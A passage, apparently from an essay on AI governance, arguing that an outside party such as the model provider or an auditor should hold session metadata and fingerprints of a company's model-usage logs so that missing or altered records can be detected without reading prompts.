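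Someone outside the company should therefore hold at least one copy. For a firm that buys access to a model, the provider is a natural choice, although it keeps no copy under zero data retention. When an AI company audits its own staff's use of its own models, it is both the provider and the operator, so an outside evaluator or auditor would have to hold the record instead.

The outside party does not need every conversation. Zhao recommends that the second record contain only the fields the auditor's rule requires, with limits on access and retention. The company could store the full transcripts and send the outside party session numbers, times, entry counts and fingerprints as the work happens. The outside party could then detect a missing session or an altered log without reading anyone's prompts, and ask for a transcript only when there was a reason to.
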